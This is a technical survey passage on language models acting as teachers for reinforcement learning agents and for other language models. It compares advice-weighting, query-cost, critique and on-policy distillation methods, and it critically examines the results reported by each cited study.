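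Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested a small Gemini model on a chess variant in which either player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another. The model named the piece it thought was royal on every turn. It made 62 captures when it was more than 50% confident that the captured piece was royal, and it was right once. This record is less bad than it looks, because a piece that the opponent leaves open to capture is less likely to be royal. The test also measured how well the model identified a hidden fact, not how well it chose moves.

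Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would stand by its answer much better than whether the answer was right. Word probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. This favours reading a teacher's word probabilities over asking how confident it is, as long as later training has not distorted them. In Hathidara's experiment, the training that improved stated confidence made entropy a worse guide than chance in two of the three settings.

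Asking the same question several times is another option, and the only one for many commercial models that don't provide their probabilities. But Shihab and colleagues point out that repeated replies to one prompt tend to contain the same error, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are correct. The prompt may cause the error, as when the order of the hosts in the prompt influenced advice on network defence.

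A student's uncertainty shows where it needs help, but not whether the teacher can give it. In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), a trained PPO student playing FrozenLake consulted a language model whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. The language models, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, almost never reached the goal when they played the test maps alone. Consulting them brought no gain on maps of the size the student had trained on, and on the largest maps a 3-billion-parameter adviser lowered the average reward from 0.79 to 0.71. The best threshold they found for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters was so high that the student seldom asked for advice. With a sufficiently large model, however, the combination reached a reward of 0.95 when the student had to transfer to maps of another size.

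### Weighting advice by uncertainty

A student can follow a suggestion more closely when the teacher is more certain, instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) estimate that certainty with dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the network's units in their setup. The program sends the same prompt through the network several times, with different units off each time, and averages the resulting action probabilities. If the answer depends on which units are active, the passes produce different probabilities and the average is spread across more actions.

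The entropy H of the average, on a scale from 0 to 1, then sets the balance between the teacher's policy π_T and the student's policy π:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − H) · π_T(a | s) + H · π(a | s).

Suppose the student is at the locked door with the key and can open the door, turn left or turn right. The student gives these actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. In the first case below, every pass through the teacher gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. In the second, half the passes give those probabilities and the other half 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. In the third, the teacher gives the wrong move with high confidence.

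| Teacher's passes | Average for open, left, right | Entropy H | Teacher's weight | Blended probability of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on opening | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Disagree | 0.60, 0.33, 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Agree on turning left | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Disagreement sharply reduces the teacher's influence, but a confident mistake gets almost full weight. The blend also has no annealing, so unless the teacher's network changes, the teacher gives the same advice with the same weight in a given state, however much the student has learned.

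Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's teacher was BERT, a small language model from 2018. They trained it to copy an oracle, a program that supplies the optimal action in every state, and it matched the oracle 90% of the time. The student then used PPO to learn a version of the key-and-door task that gave extra rewards for fetching the key and opening the door. Over 3,040 episodes, reward levelled off at about 1.6 with the weighted advice and 0.4 without a teacher.

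Dropout contributed very little. The area under the reward curve was 4,319 with dropout and 4,240 without it, a difference of less than 2%, measured on a single seed. Dropout also made entropy only slightly better at flagging wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, entropy exceeded 0.5 in 80% of cases with dropout and 76% without it. In one such case, the advice to a student facing a wall was to turn the wrong way, and entropy was 0.67. In another, without dropout, the advice was to walk into a wall, and entropy was only 0.23.

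A linear schedule that reduced the teacher's weight from 1 to 0 did much worse, with an area of 2,978. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison conclude that weighting by uncertainty works better than a fixed schedule. But reward fell as the schedule removed the teacher, which suggests that the student had not learned to do the task alone. The uncertainty rule never removes the teacher, so reward could stay high even if the student had learned nothing.

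The same doubt applies to ULPS, a successor described in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained BERT on 21,500 examples from A*, a search algorithm that finds the shortest route to the key, the door and the goal. BERT then matched A* in 99.17% of states. During the student's training, the program averaged the results of eight dropout passes through BERT for each move and blended BERT's policy with the student's using the same formula. The students trained for 1,000 episodes of up to 50 steps.

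| Method | Success, 4 × 4 grid | Average steps, 4 × 4 grid | Success, 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULPS | 99.9% | 7.2 | 99.7% |
| Same teacher without dropout | 94.0% | 18.4 | 72.3% |
| Teacher's weight falls steadily to zero | 74.9% | 15.8 | 0.1% |
| Unaided PPO | 5.9% | 35.5 | 0.0% |

These percentages cover all training episodes, including the first. On the small grid, ULPS failed in only one of 1,000 episodes, so it was solving the task before the student could have learned it. Most of the successes came from BERT, which had learned the solution from A*. The formula doesn't produce the smooth handover from teacher to student that Bhatta and colleagues describe, and they report no test of the student alone. Their algorithm also stores the blended policy's moves for PPO with no stated correction, so PPO may wrongly treat the teacher's moves as the student's own.

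ULPS therefore provides no evidence about general-purpose advice from a language model. Anyone who can run A* on the grid already has the optimal moves, and the key, the door and the goal are always in the same places on a grid of a given size. The study can test the blending rule, for which the gap between 72.3% and 99.7% on the large grid looks impressive.

That gap comes from one seed, however, and some of the other figures are hard to explain. With a steadily falling weight, the teacher is in full control at the start, so a teacher that almost always succeeds under ULPS should have produced many early successes on the large grid, but it produced only one. Bhatta and colleagues also tried nine combinations of dropout rate and number of passes. Eight reached the goal in about seven steps. The ninth, with the lowest dropout rate and only four passes, averaged 50 steps, the limit, but a failure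 that abrupt could easily be due to an unstable run.

The calibration figures are also mixed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.20, up from 0.15 in the earlier study. If the advice was right 99% of the time, a gap of that size means BERT's confidence was too low, whereas models are usually overconfident. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, improved from 0.20 to 0.06. Much of that improvement may reflect better advice, since a teacher that is nearly always right makes few confident mistakes.

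### Damaging the advice on purpose

Kadkol and Wong's experiment with the box-fetching task is more informative about bad advice because they knew exactly which of the model's eight rules they had replaced with random moves. They damaged one or two rules at a time, chosen from the five for going to the key, going to the door, going to the box, picking up the key and opening the door. They left the rules for going to a free spot, dropping the key there and picking up the box intact. They tested all 15 combinations with five seeds each.

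Students with damaged advice ended well above unaided students, which stayed near zero, in all 15 versions. Losing the walk to the door did less harm than losing the walk to the box. Without the walk to the door, the rules alone earned about 0.56, and the student still reached a high return after a short delay. Most students with two damaged rules reached a high return after 1 to 1.5 million steps.

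All of these students started from state values. The collapse between 500,000 and one million steps affected only students that started from the advice's action values. The way Kadkol and Wong built the two starting points helps explain this difference.

For the action-value start, Kadkol and Wong ran the damaged rules, kept only the successful episodes and trained the student's Q-network on them. Suppose the rule for walking to the box is missing and one episode succeeded after a lucky left turn at a certain spot. The network may give turning left a value of 0.6 there, but its values for the other moves are guesses because the data contains no examples of them. The student starts by repeating what the advice did, including its mistakes, which it has to unlearn from experience. Its return is high at first, but according to Kadkol and Wong, new updates then overwrite the copied behaviour before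 the student has learned anything to replace it.

The state-value start takes three steps. A network first learns to imitate the damaged rules from 200 episodes, including the failures. It then plays another 200 episodes itself, and a second network learns to predict the return that followed each observation. Finally, Kadkol and Wong copy this prediction V(o), where o is what the student observes, into the Q-network for every action:

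Q(o, a) = V(o) for all a.

At the spot in the example, every move might start at 0.3, the average return from there. These values mark the spot as fairly promising but give the student no preferred move to unlearn. Its return therefore starts near zero and, with most of the single-rule versions, reaches about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. After two million steps, students with the action-value start had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 in the single-rule versions, and to about 0.2 when moves were random for both picking up the key and going to the box.

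Bad advice can't be the whole reason for the collapse. Replacing the key pickup with random moves hardly weakened the rules, yet the student with the action-value start also collapsed, though later. How the advice faded doesn't explain the collapse either, because both groups had the same schedule. The two starting points differ in more than whether they copy actions. One uses only successful episodes and passes the reward back a few steps per update, while the other includes failures and learns from the return of the whole episode. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

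Random moves are also a mild kind of damage, because they always leave some chance of the right action, unlike a teacher that is consistently wrong. The real faults that Kadkol and Wong saw in the model's programs were consistent, such as walking in circles or switching back and forth between two actions. To imitate the programs' range of quality, they wrote three sets of rules by hand and trained students with the action-value start. The worst set reacted only to the square directly ahead and never checked whether the student had the key. On the simple unlocking task, students with all three sets ended up about equally good. On the box-fetching task, students with the worst set levelled off at a return of about 0.1, while the others began at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

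Before any student saw the advice, people had also inspected the model's programs and had the model fix the worst faults, which took about six rounds for the longest task. The results therefore describe advice that had been checked and then lost one or two known parts. Such advice is probably easier to learn from than a model's first attempt.

A filter could catch bad advice during training, but it also blocks good advice. Shihab and colleagues tested their filter, which compares a suggested action with the student's own value estimates, by corrupting half of the replies. Without the filter, the student carried out every corrupted suggestion. With it, the student carried out about 47% of the corrupted suggestions and 65% of the correct ones. Returns were still slightly higher without the filter, by 0.022 (±0.022) on one task and 0.026 (±0.015) on the other. Early in training, the student's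 value estimates are too uncertain to confirm good advice. In a separate test on a small artificial problem, the filter accepted 18% of wrong suggestions, while a rule based on uncertainty alone, which reused stored advice wherever the value estimates varied little, accepted all of them.

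## What the advice costs

Most of the experiments so far measure a teacher's benefit in environment steps or in reward, and neither shows what the teaching cost. There are five main costs, and a design that lowers one often raises another:

- Queries use up the advice budget.
- Training stops while the program waits for replies.
- Someone pays for the model, either in fees to the company that runs it or in hardware for a local copy.
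- Some designs need extra training runs to choose a setting or test a candidate, as in Eureka's search of up to 400 runs per task.
- People write prompts, turn states into text and check what the model produces.

Toral and Lazebnik faced most of these demands even in three simple games. They wrote code to describe each game and did extra runs to find, by trial and error, how long the teacher's influence should take to fade. They used small open models on their own machines because commercial models would have cost too much for long experiments.

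### When fewer steps take longer

Toral and Lazebnik's schedule determines how often the student consults the teacher. In Snake, the probability averages 0.55 over the first 1,000 steps and is 0.1 for the other 7,000, so the expected number of consultations is

1,000 × 0.55 + 7,000 × 0.1 = 1,250.

More than half of these consultations, 700, come after the probability has reached its minimum, when the student should need the least help. The same calculation gives 2,850 consultations in Blackjack and 1,450 in Connect Four. If every consultation is a new query, the total wait in one run is the number of consultations multiplied by the model's average response time.

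| Game | Consultations | Llama 3.1 | Vicuna | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 2,850 | 2.0 hours | 5.8 hours | 23.7 hours |
| Connect Four | 1,450 | 1.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 83.8 hours |
| Snake | 1,250 | 1.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 9.8 hours |

The true figures are probably a little higher, because the program queries the model again after an illegal move. They also depend on the hardware. DeepSeek-R1 ran on a laptop, while the other two models ran on a one-seventh share of a data-centre graphics processor. But DeepSeek-R1 responds slowly mainly because it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

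An unaided student does not have this wait. Even if advice from Llama, the fastest teacher, made all 8,000 steps of unaided training in Snake unnecessary, using it would save time only if each step took more than about half a second, because the wait is 4,200 seconds. With DeepSeek-R1, each step would have to take more than 4.4 seconds. A computer can simulate a step of Snake in a tiny fraction of that time, and Toral and Lazebnik acknowledge that training with a teacher took considerably longer. Advice is more likely to save time when steps are slow, as they can be on a physical machine.

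Their paper also reports that reusing advice from DeepSeek-R1 saved between 46 and 596 minutes compared with querying the model every time, not compared with learning unaided. Each figure is the number of reuses multiplied by the average response time. In Connect Four, the student reused advice 172 times and a reply took 208 seconds, which gives 596 minutes. That reduces the wait from about 84 hours to 74. The paper gives no learning score for DeepSeek-R1 in this game, so the benefit of the remaining 74 hours of waiting is unknown.

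Reusing advice works best when the same states come up often. Reused advice covered about a third of the expected consultations in Blackjack, which has few distinct states, but only about 8% in Snake.

In November 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the model, one of the strongest on sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Toral and Lazebnik's Snake prompt, including its grid and instructions, is roughly 500 tokens long, and a reply that contains only the action might take 20. At those lengths, 1,250 queries would cost about $6. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per query, they would cost about $56.

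These amounts are small, but they apply to one short run. Querying the same model at every step of a million-step run would cost about $4,800 without reasoning and $44,800 with it, and researchers usually repeat each run with several seeds. Anthropic offers a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Sending queries from several students at once also shortens the wait, without changing the cost per query.

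### Storing advice in a graph

Toral and Lazebnik's program can reuse advice only when the student returns to exactly the same state. *MIRA*, a system that Nourzad and Joe-Wong published in February 2026, stores advice in a form that applies more widely. Its memory is a graph that links the final goal to subgoals, such as "pick up key" and "open door", and each subgoal to short sequences of observations and actions that help reach it. Each sequence has a confidence score and an estimate of how much progress it makes.

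Before training, the language model supplies the first version of the graph from a full description of the task. The student then improves it. If the student finds a better way to reach a subgoal, its own sequence replaces the stored one. If it succeeds with a sequence that had low confidence, the confidence rises. The program deletes sequences that have gone unused for 100 episodes, except those that lead to the final goal.

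During training, the program compares each of the student's steps with the stored sequences and calculates a utility

U = c · v · g · m,

where c is the confidence in the stored sequence, v its estimated progress, g how well its subgoal fits what the student is currently trying to do, and m how closely the step matches. In the grid worlds, m is 1 if the position, direction and action all agree, 0.7 if only the direction differs, 0.4 for a weaker match and 0 for no match. The program then adds the utility to the advantage that PPO uses:

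Ã = ηA + ξU.

Suppose the student has the key and takes a step towards the door that exactly matches a stored sequence with a confidence of 0.8 and estimated progress of 0.5. If the subgoal also fits, the utility U is 0.4. A student that has never reached the goal has an advantage A of about zero, so ordinary PPO learns almost nothing from the step. With ξ = 0.25, MIRA gives the step an advantage of 0.1, and PPO makes it more likely. As training continues, ξ falls to zero and η rises to 1, so the student eventually learns from the task's reward alone. U is never added to the reward, so a bad stored sequence doesn't directly distort the student's value estimates.

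The program queries the model again only if the utility stays near zero for several episodes in a row, which suggests that the graph has nothing useful for the states the student is reaching. This query includes only the student's recent observations. The model can reply with a short plan, which goes into the graph, or name an action to discourage, which slightly lowers that action's score in the student's policy.

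A filter discards replies with low confidence. If the program can read the model's token probabilities, it keeps a reply only if their geometric mean is at least 0.65. If it can't, it collects three replies and keeps an answer only if at least two agree. This triples the output for each question, and it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

### Thirty queries against five hundred

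Nourzad and Joe-Wong compared MIRA with two other systems on a key-and-door task with distracting objects. One was LLM4Teach, in which the student imitates the language model's choices, and the other was the plan-based reward shaping of Bhambri and colleagues. MIRA's teacher was GPT-o4-mini, and the results are averages over four seeds.

MIRA used about 30 queries per run, seven of them before training. LLM4Teach used more than 500 queries before its policy stabilised, and the shaping method used more than 50, one for each layout. MIRA started more slowly than both but later overtook the shaping method and matched LLM4Teach's final return.

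The two systems also had similar average returns on new layouts of four other tasks:

| Task | PPO success | LLM4Teach success | MIRA success | LLM4Teach return | MIRA return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 2.3% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.912 | 0.898 |
| LavaCrossing | 1.7% | 93.1% | 91.3% | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| RedBlueDoor | 3.6% | 95.6% | 94.4% | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| RedBall | 53.9% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 0.946 | 0.942 |

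None of the differences between MIRA and LLM4Teach was statistically significant, but with four seeds a test can easily miss a real difference. In DoorKey, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in return runs from 0.18 in MIRA's favour to 0.21 in LLM4Teach's. On new DoorKey layouts, MIRA's success rate was 95.3%, compared with 89.7% for a hierarchical learner with ready-made skills, although the paper's main text describes MIRA's rate in DoorKey as roughly twice as high.

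Nourzad and Joe-Wong ran the comparison themselves, and the query counts depend on how they set up the rival systems. Their version of LLM4Teach queried the model for every step in a training batch. A version that stored the model's replies and reused them when states repeated might have needed far fewer queries.

A separate test in DoorKey varied the number of queries during training, with all students starting from the same graph. Without further queries, the final return was 0.295, compared with 0.009 for plain PPO. It rose to 0.902 with ten further queries and 0.910 with twenty. Most of the gain in final return therefore came from the first ten, though students with twenty learned faster.

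The choice of teacher mattered as well. The student did poorly with Gemma 3 because Gemma recommended checking the door after every pickup. With Claude Sonnet 4, the student improved early, stalled and later recovered. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o4-mini led to fast early learning, and GPT-o4-mini produced the highest final return. GPT-o4-mini tended to suggest sequences that began after the key pickup, while Claude planned the whole route. Nourzad and Joe-Wong argue that the shorter sequences often help more because the student learns the layout while it searches for the key.

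Another test of MIRA replaced GPT-o4-mini with Gemini late in training and switched off the filter. Learning slowed and the final return dropped slightly, but the student's performance didn't collapse. By then, the graph already contained much of the student's own experience, so the test shows little about how bad advice at the start of training would affect MIRA.

MIRA with queries during training took longer per step than plain PPO, but it reached a return of 0.5 sooner than the version without those queries because it wasted less time exploring. A few queries can thus save time even when each one causes a delay. Plain PPO reached a return of 0.5 only in FrozenLake.

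It is less clear whether MIRA saves much money. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, with the same 500-token prompts and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 500 queries cost about $22 and 30 queries cost about $1.30. MIRA also needs rules that match subgoals and compare steps, and a weight ξ tuned for each task. In a small grid world, the labor for this setup could easily cost more than the queries MIRA saves. Saving queries would matter more in long runs or with a slow model.

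### Learning when to ask

A student can also learn when a query is worth making. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) developed a system that does this, When2Ask, in *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM*. The language model chooses among ready-made skills, such as going to an object or picking it up, and a small network decides at each step whether to ask for a new plan or continue with the current one. The network learns when to ask through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for queries that leave the plan unchanged. On the key-and-door task, it could learn to ask when the key comes into view but not at every step on the way to the key.

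When2Ask queried the language model about 3 to 7 times per episode, compared with 26 to 62 when the student always asked. But the finished agent still depends on the language model. With Claude Fable 5.2 and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each query would cost 4.5 cents, so five queries per episode would cost about 22 cents. After about 250 episodes, the total would pass the $56 calculated for a whole training run in Snake, where the finished student needs no teacher. When2Ask also requires people to program the skills and a translator that turns observations into text.

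*LaGR-SEQ* (2023) trains a second reinforcement learning agent to decide when to query. In the basic method, the program queries the model each time the student earns a positive reward, and the model tries to complete the solution from what the student has done so far. The second agent earns a high reward when the reply is useful and a low or negative one when it is poor, so it learns to avoid querying in states that give the model too little information. Some queries must return bad replies before the agent can learn this, and the program needs a way to evaluate the replies. Querying after a positive reward also suits the key-and-door task poorly, because the student gets no reward until it has reached the goal.

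Shihab and colleagues varied the penalty their selective system places on each query, measured in units of return. On the BabyAI task of walking to a lone object, the system made 4.16 queries per episode at a penalty of zero, 0.56 at 0.01 and none at 0.05. A designer can therefore use the penalty to control the number of queries. The system is less good at detecting when help is unnecessary. It still made about 90 queries on a simple image-based task that the student could already solve unaided.

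The system made only 75 to 82 queries over 60 episodes of the BabyAI task, but that count excludes the work of calibrating its predictions beforehand, which required a separate set of possible queries and paired simulator runs that started from identical states. Spending the same query budget at the start of training did about as well and needs no such calibration, so it is a sensible first option for a designer with a small budget.

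Asking only when the student is uncertain doesn't always save queries either. Monteiro and colleagues ran 22 searches to find good uncertainty thresholds for their FrozenLake students. On 7 × 7 maps, the best threshold for the 72-billion-parameter teacher was so low that the student consulted the teacher at almost every step. Measuring uncertainty also took computation, since the program ran the student's network 100 times for each decision. These runs take far less computation than a query to a large model, but they add up when the student rarely asks.

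A designer can also use a cheaper teacher for some queries. *WhatWhen2Ask*, an MIT thesis, describes a DQN student that chooses when to query two models, the open BLIP-2 and the commercial GPT-4o. This can reduce the average price of a query, but it adds another decision the system can get wrong.

### Asking once, before training

Most of the waiting disappears if the language model writes a program before training begins, as in RLingua, CAMEL, and Kadkol and Wong's system. The student can consult the program at every step for almost no money, however long training lasts. Writing a program and revising it six times, with 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each time, would cost about 84 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, less than the cost of the 1,250 short replies in Snake.

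The main burden is then human work, since all three systems relied on people to watch the programs and either correct them or choose among them. Kadkol and Wong's longest task took about six rounds of correction, which would add up to about two hours of work if each round took 20 minutes. Someone must also give the program access to the facts it uses, such as an object's exact position, which the student may not be able to see.

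A fixed program also can't respond to what happens during training. If it has no rule for a situation that the student often reaches, it will give the same poor advice each time until someone notices. In MIRA's DoorKey test, ten later queries raised the final return from 0.295 to 0.902. This is only indirect evidence that they would help a fixed program, because MIRA's graph contains suggested sequences, not a program that can choose a move in any state. Kadkol and Wong's students learned well from fixed rules, even damaged ones, so a good program may need no later help.

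Extra training runs can replace some of the human checking, as they do in Eureka's search. Writing 400 reward functions of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $16 in output tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Training a student on each one to test it will probably cost far more, unless the simulator is very fast.

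## Experiments in which the student is itself a language model

After their initial training on text, language models usually go through reinforcement learning, often on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The student in these experiments has billions of parameters and already knows a great deal, but its reward is as sparse as in the key-and-door task. It may write thousands of words of reasoning and then receive only a 1 if the final answer is right or a 0 if it is wrong.

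*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the basic terms of reinforcement learning carry over to a student that is a language model. The policy is the language model. The state is the question plus everything the student has written so far, and an action is the next token. The environment only appends that token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the student.

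### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

The most common algorithms for this kind of training, according to Yang and colleagues' survey, do without a learned estimate of V(s). The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student answers the same question several times, often eight, and a program checks each answer. The advantage of attempt i is its reward R_i compared with the rest of the group:

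A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

If one attempt in eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The update works much as in PPO, with the same clipping.

If all eight attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question. This happens often on hard questions. A student that succeeds 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of at least one success in eight attempts, so it learns nothing from about 92 in 100 groups of eight. If a hint raises its success rate to 30%, that chance rises to 94% (1 − 0.7⁸).

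### Adding a teacher's solution to the group

One remedy is to add a correct solution to the group. LUFFY, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), combines seven attempts by the student with one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions in advance, and a program removed the wrong ones.

LUFFY leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If the student's seven attempts all fail, the teacher's solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the teacher's solution has an advantage of 0.125, the same as each of the student's successes. The teacher's influence on a question therefore fades as the student masters it, without an annealing schedule.

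Because the student did not write the teacher's solution, LUFFY weights each token in it by π, the student's probability of writing that token. The student therefore learns little from tokens it is unlikely to write, which are the ones it most needs to learn. With an advantage of 1, the gradient with respect to a token's logit is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 for a token the student would write half the time and only 0.01 for one it would write 1% of the time. Yan and colleagues replaced π with π/(π + 0.1), which changes these gradients to 0.07 and 0.08. Without this change, students improved quickly and then levelled off, because they soon stopped trying different approaches.

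When the student was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the training reward on a hard set of questions fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but kept rising with LUFFY. On a stronger student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY also did better than training the student on the teacher's solutions first and then applying reinforcement learning.

That second result did not hold up. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced it to faults in the software that had trained the comparison models. The software split each batch of solutions into portions and should have added up their gradients, but it passed only the first portion's gradient to the optimiser. A smaller fault gave portions equal weight even when they contained different amounts of text. The table gives the students' average scores on six mathematics tests, taken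 without a teacher.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5 | – |
| Imitation of the teacher's solutions only | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once, but even the 50.1 originally reported for it is below their score for imitation alone. The gap was wider with Llama 3.1, where, on a smaller set of tests, a warm start followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7 and the best method that mixes imitation with reinforcement learning reached 21.5. After the warm start, the Llama student began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. LUFFY's training reward started near zero and hardly rose in 500 steps.

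The teacher's solutions still help. All the methods in the lower three rows use them, and the student that learned without them reached only 45.5. The solutions seem to help more as a warm start than as members of the group. The student answers the test questions alone, so the gain persists without the teacher.

### Hints and critiques

Prefix-RFT, one of the methods in Limozin and colleagues' comparison, leaves more of the work to the student. It gives the student the beginning of an expert's solution as a hint and has it write the rest. Its developers reported an average score of 51.8 on the same six tests, slightly above LUFFY's and slightly below the corrected score for imitation alone.

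A teacher can critique the student's failed solutions. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter student that had stopped improving under GRPO and still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When told that its solution was wrong and asked to try again, the student solved 7% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique written by a language model, it solved 55%.

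The training method uses critiques only when every attempt at a question has failed. The student rewrites its solutions with the critiques in its prompt, and the program adds some of the new solutions to the group of attempts, choosing correct ones first. The update uses the student's probability of writing each new solution from the question alone, because a student that had practised only with critiques might need them later.

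The student averaged 47.1 on eight sets of questions when tested without critiques, compared with 42.7 for the better of two GRPO versions. Nearly two thirds of this gain comes from one competition test with 40 questions, on which the student got nine more right. The critiques themselves account for little of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, training on rewritten solutions raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing the better rewrites by another 0.7, and LUFFY's reweighting of unlikely tokens by 3.1.

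The student could also serve as its own critic. Qwen3-8B, a stronger student, averaged 68.1 with its own critiques and 68.3 with outside ones, compared with 64.5 for GRPO.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called GOLF. GOLF puts all the failed attempts at a question and their critiques into one prompt, so the student can combine ideas from several of them. If the whole group has failed and a rewritten solution is correct, that solution replaces one of the failures. This reduced the number of groups without any reward by 32%. Adding a rewrite to every group worked clearly worse, so here too the help was most useful when limited to questions where the student was stuck.

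On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 58.5 after training with GOLF, 55.5 with Critique-GRPO and 55.1 with GRPO. On the 2025 competition, the scores were 41.7, 37.9 and 38.0. Critique-GRPO's advantage over GRPO almost disappeared for this student, though the mathematics critiques here contained little beyond the verdict and the correct answer. GOLF's students also took these tests without critiques, so their gains persist when critiques are no longer provided.

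### Teachers that score every token

With on-policy distillation, a student can learn from a group of failures without anyone correcting them. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at the same point. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company, sets the advantage of each token to

A = log π_T − log π,

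where π_T is the teacher's probability and π the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 0.18. This is the same idea as kickstarting a small policy with an imitation loss, applied to text.

The scores can show where an answer went wrong. In one example, a student was asked how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and overlooked that ice melts. The teacher's scores were lowest for the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got hardly any penalty, because it followed from the text before it.

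On-policy distillation takes little compute because the teacher processes the student's finished answer in a single pass instead of writing its own. The Qwen3 Technical Report gives results for a student that had already been trained to imitate a teacher's solutions and scored 55.0 on the 2024 AIME. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800. The student took the test alone, so this gain also persists without the teacher.

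Thinking Machines obtained a similar result with its own version, in which a student's score rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimates that reaching 70% by imitating more solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The upper figure includes the computation the teacher would use to write those solutions, and both figures depend on extrapolating a learning curve from 400,000 questions to two million. None of these comparisons includes the computation needed to train a teacher when no suitable model already exists.

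Developers now use on-policy distillation to train large models too. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers.

A stronger teacher does not always help, however. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had improved and used its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained. It fell to the same level with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The two teachers apparently made almost the same choices on the student's text.

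Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs abilities the student has not already encountered in training, and a way of reasoning similar enough to the student's. Teachers that had gone through additional reinforcement learning produced much larger gains than teachers of the same size that had not. When the two models reasoned too differently, first training the student on the teacher's solutions helped. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared four teachers for one small student and found that the one with the highest test scores was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether it gave higher probabilities to the tokens in the student's correct answers than to those in its wrong ones.

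Long answers cause further problems. A student's reasoning can drift into text that the teacher would never have written, and Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found that the teacher's probabilities are unreliable on such text. Li and colleagues also found that the quality of the scores declined towards the end of long answers. To address this, Fu and colleagues compared the two models on several tokens to which the teacher assigned high probability, instead of only on the token the student wrote. This change and two smaller ones improved performance by 19.8% over the standard method. Training can still stall, however, and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports runs across several models and tasks in which the loss stopped falling while student and teacher still differed considerably.

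### Students that surpass weaker teachers

On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher, so a weaker teacher lowers the student's performance. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, measured this with a student that scored 56.7 on the 2024 AIME and a teacher that scored 51.3. After ordinary distillation, the student scored about 50.

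The weak teacher may still have learned something useful from its own reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues isolate this by comparing the teacher with its earlier self. The reward for each token becomes

r = log π_T − log π_ref,

where π_ref is the teacher's probability before its reinforcement learning. Suppose that reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of stopping to check a result from 0.1 to 0.3, and that the student already checks with probability 0.5. Ordinary distillation gives checking an advantage of log(0.3/0.5), or −0.5, and so discourages it. The new reward is log(0.3/0.1), or 1.1, which encourages the student to check even more. A KL penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

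All three students in the main experiment improved, including the two that were already better than the teacher on both tests.

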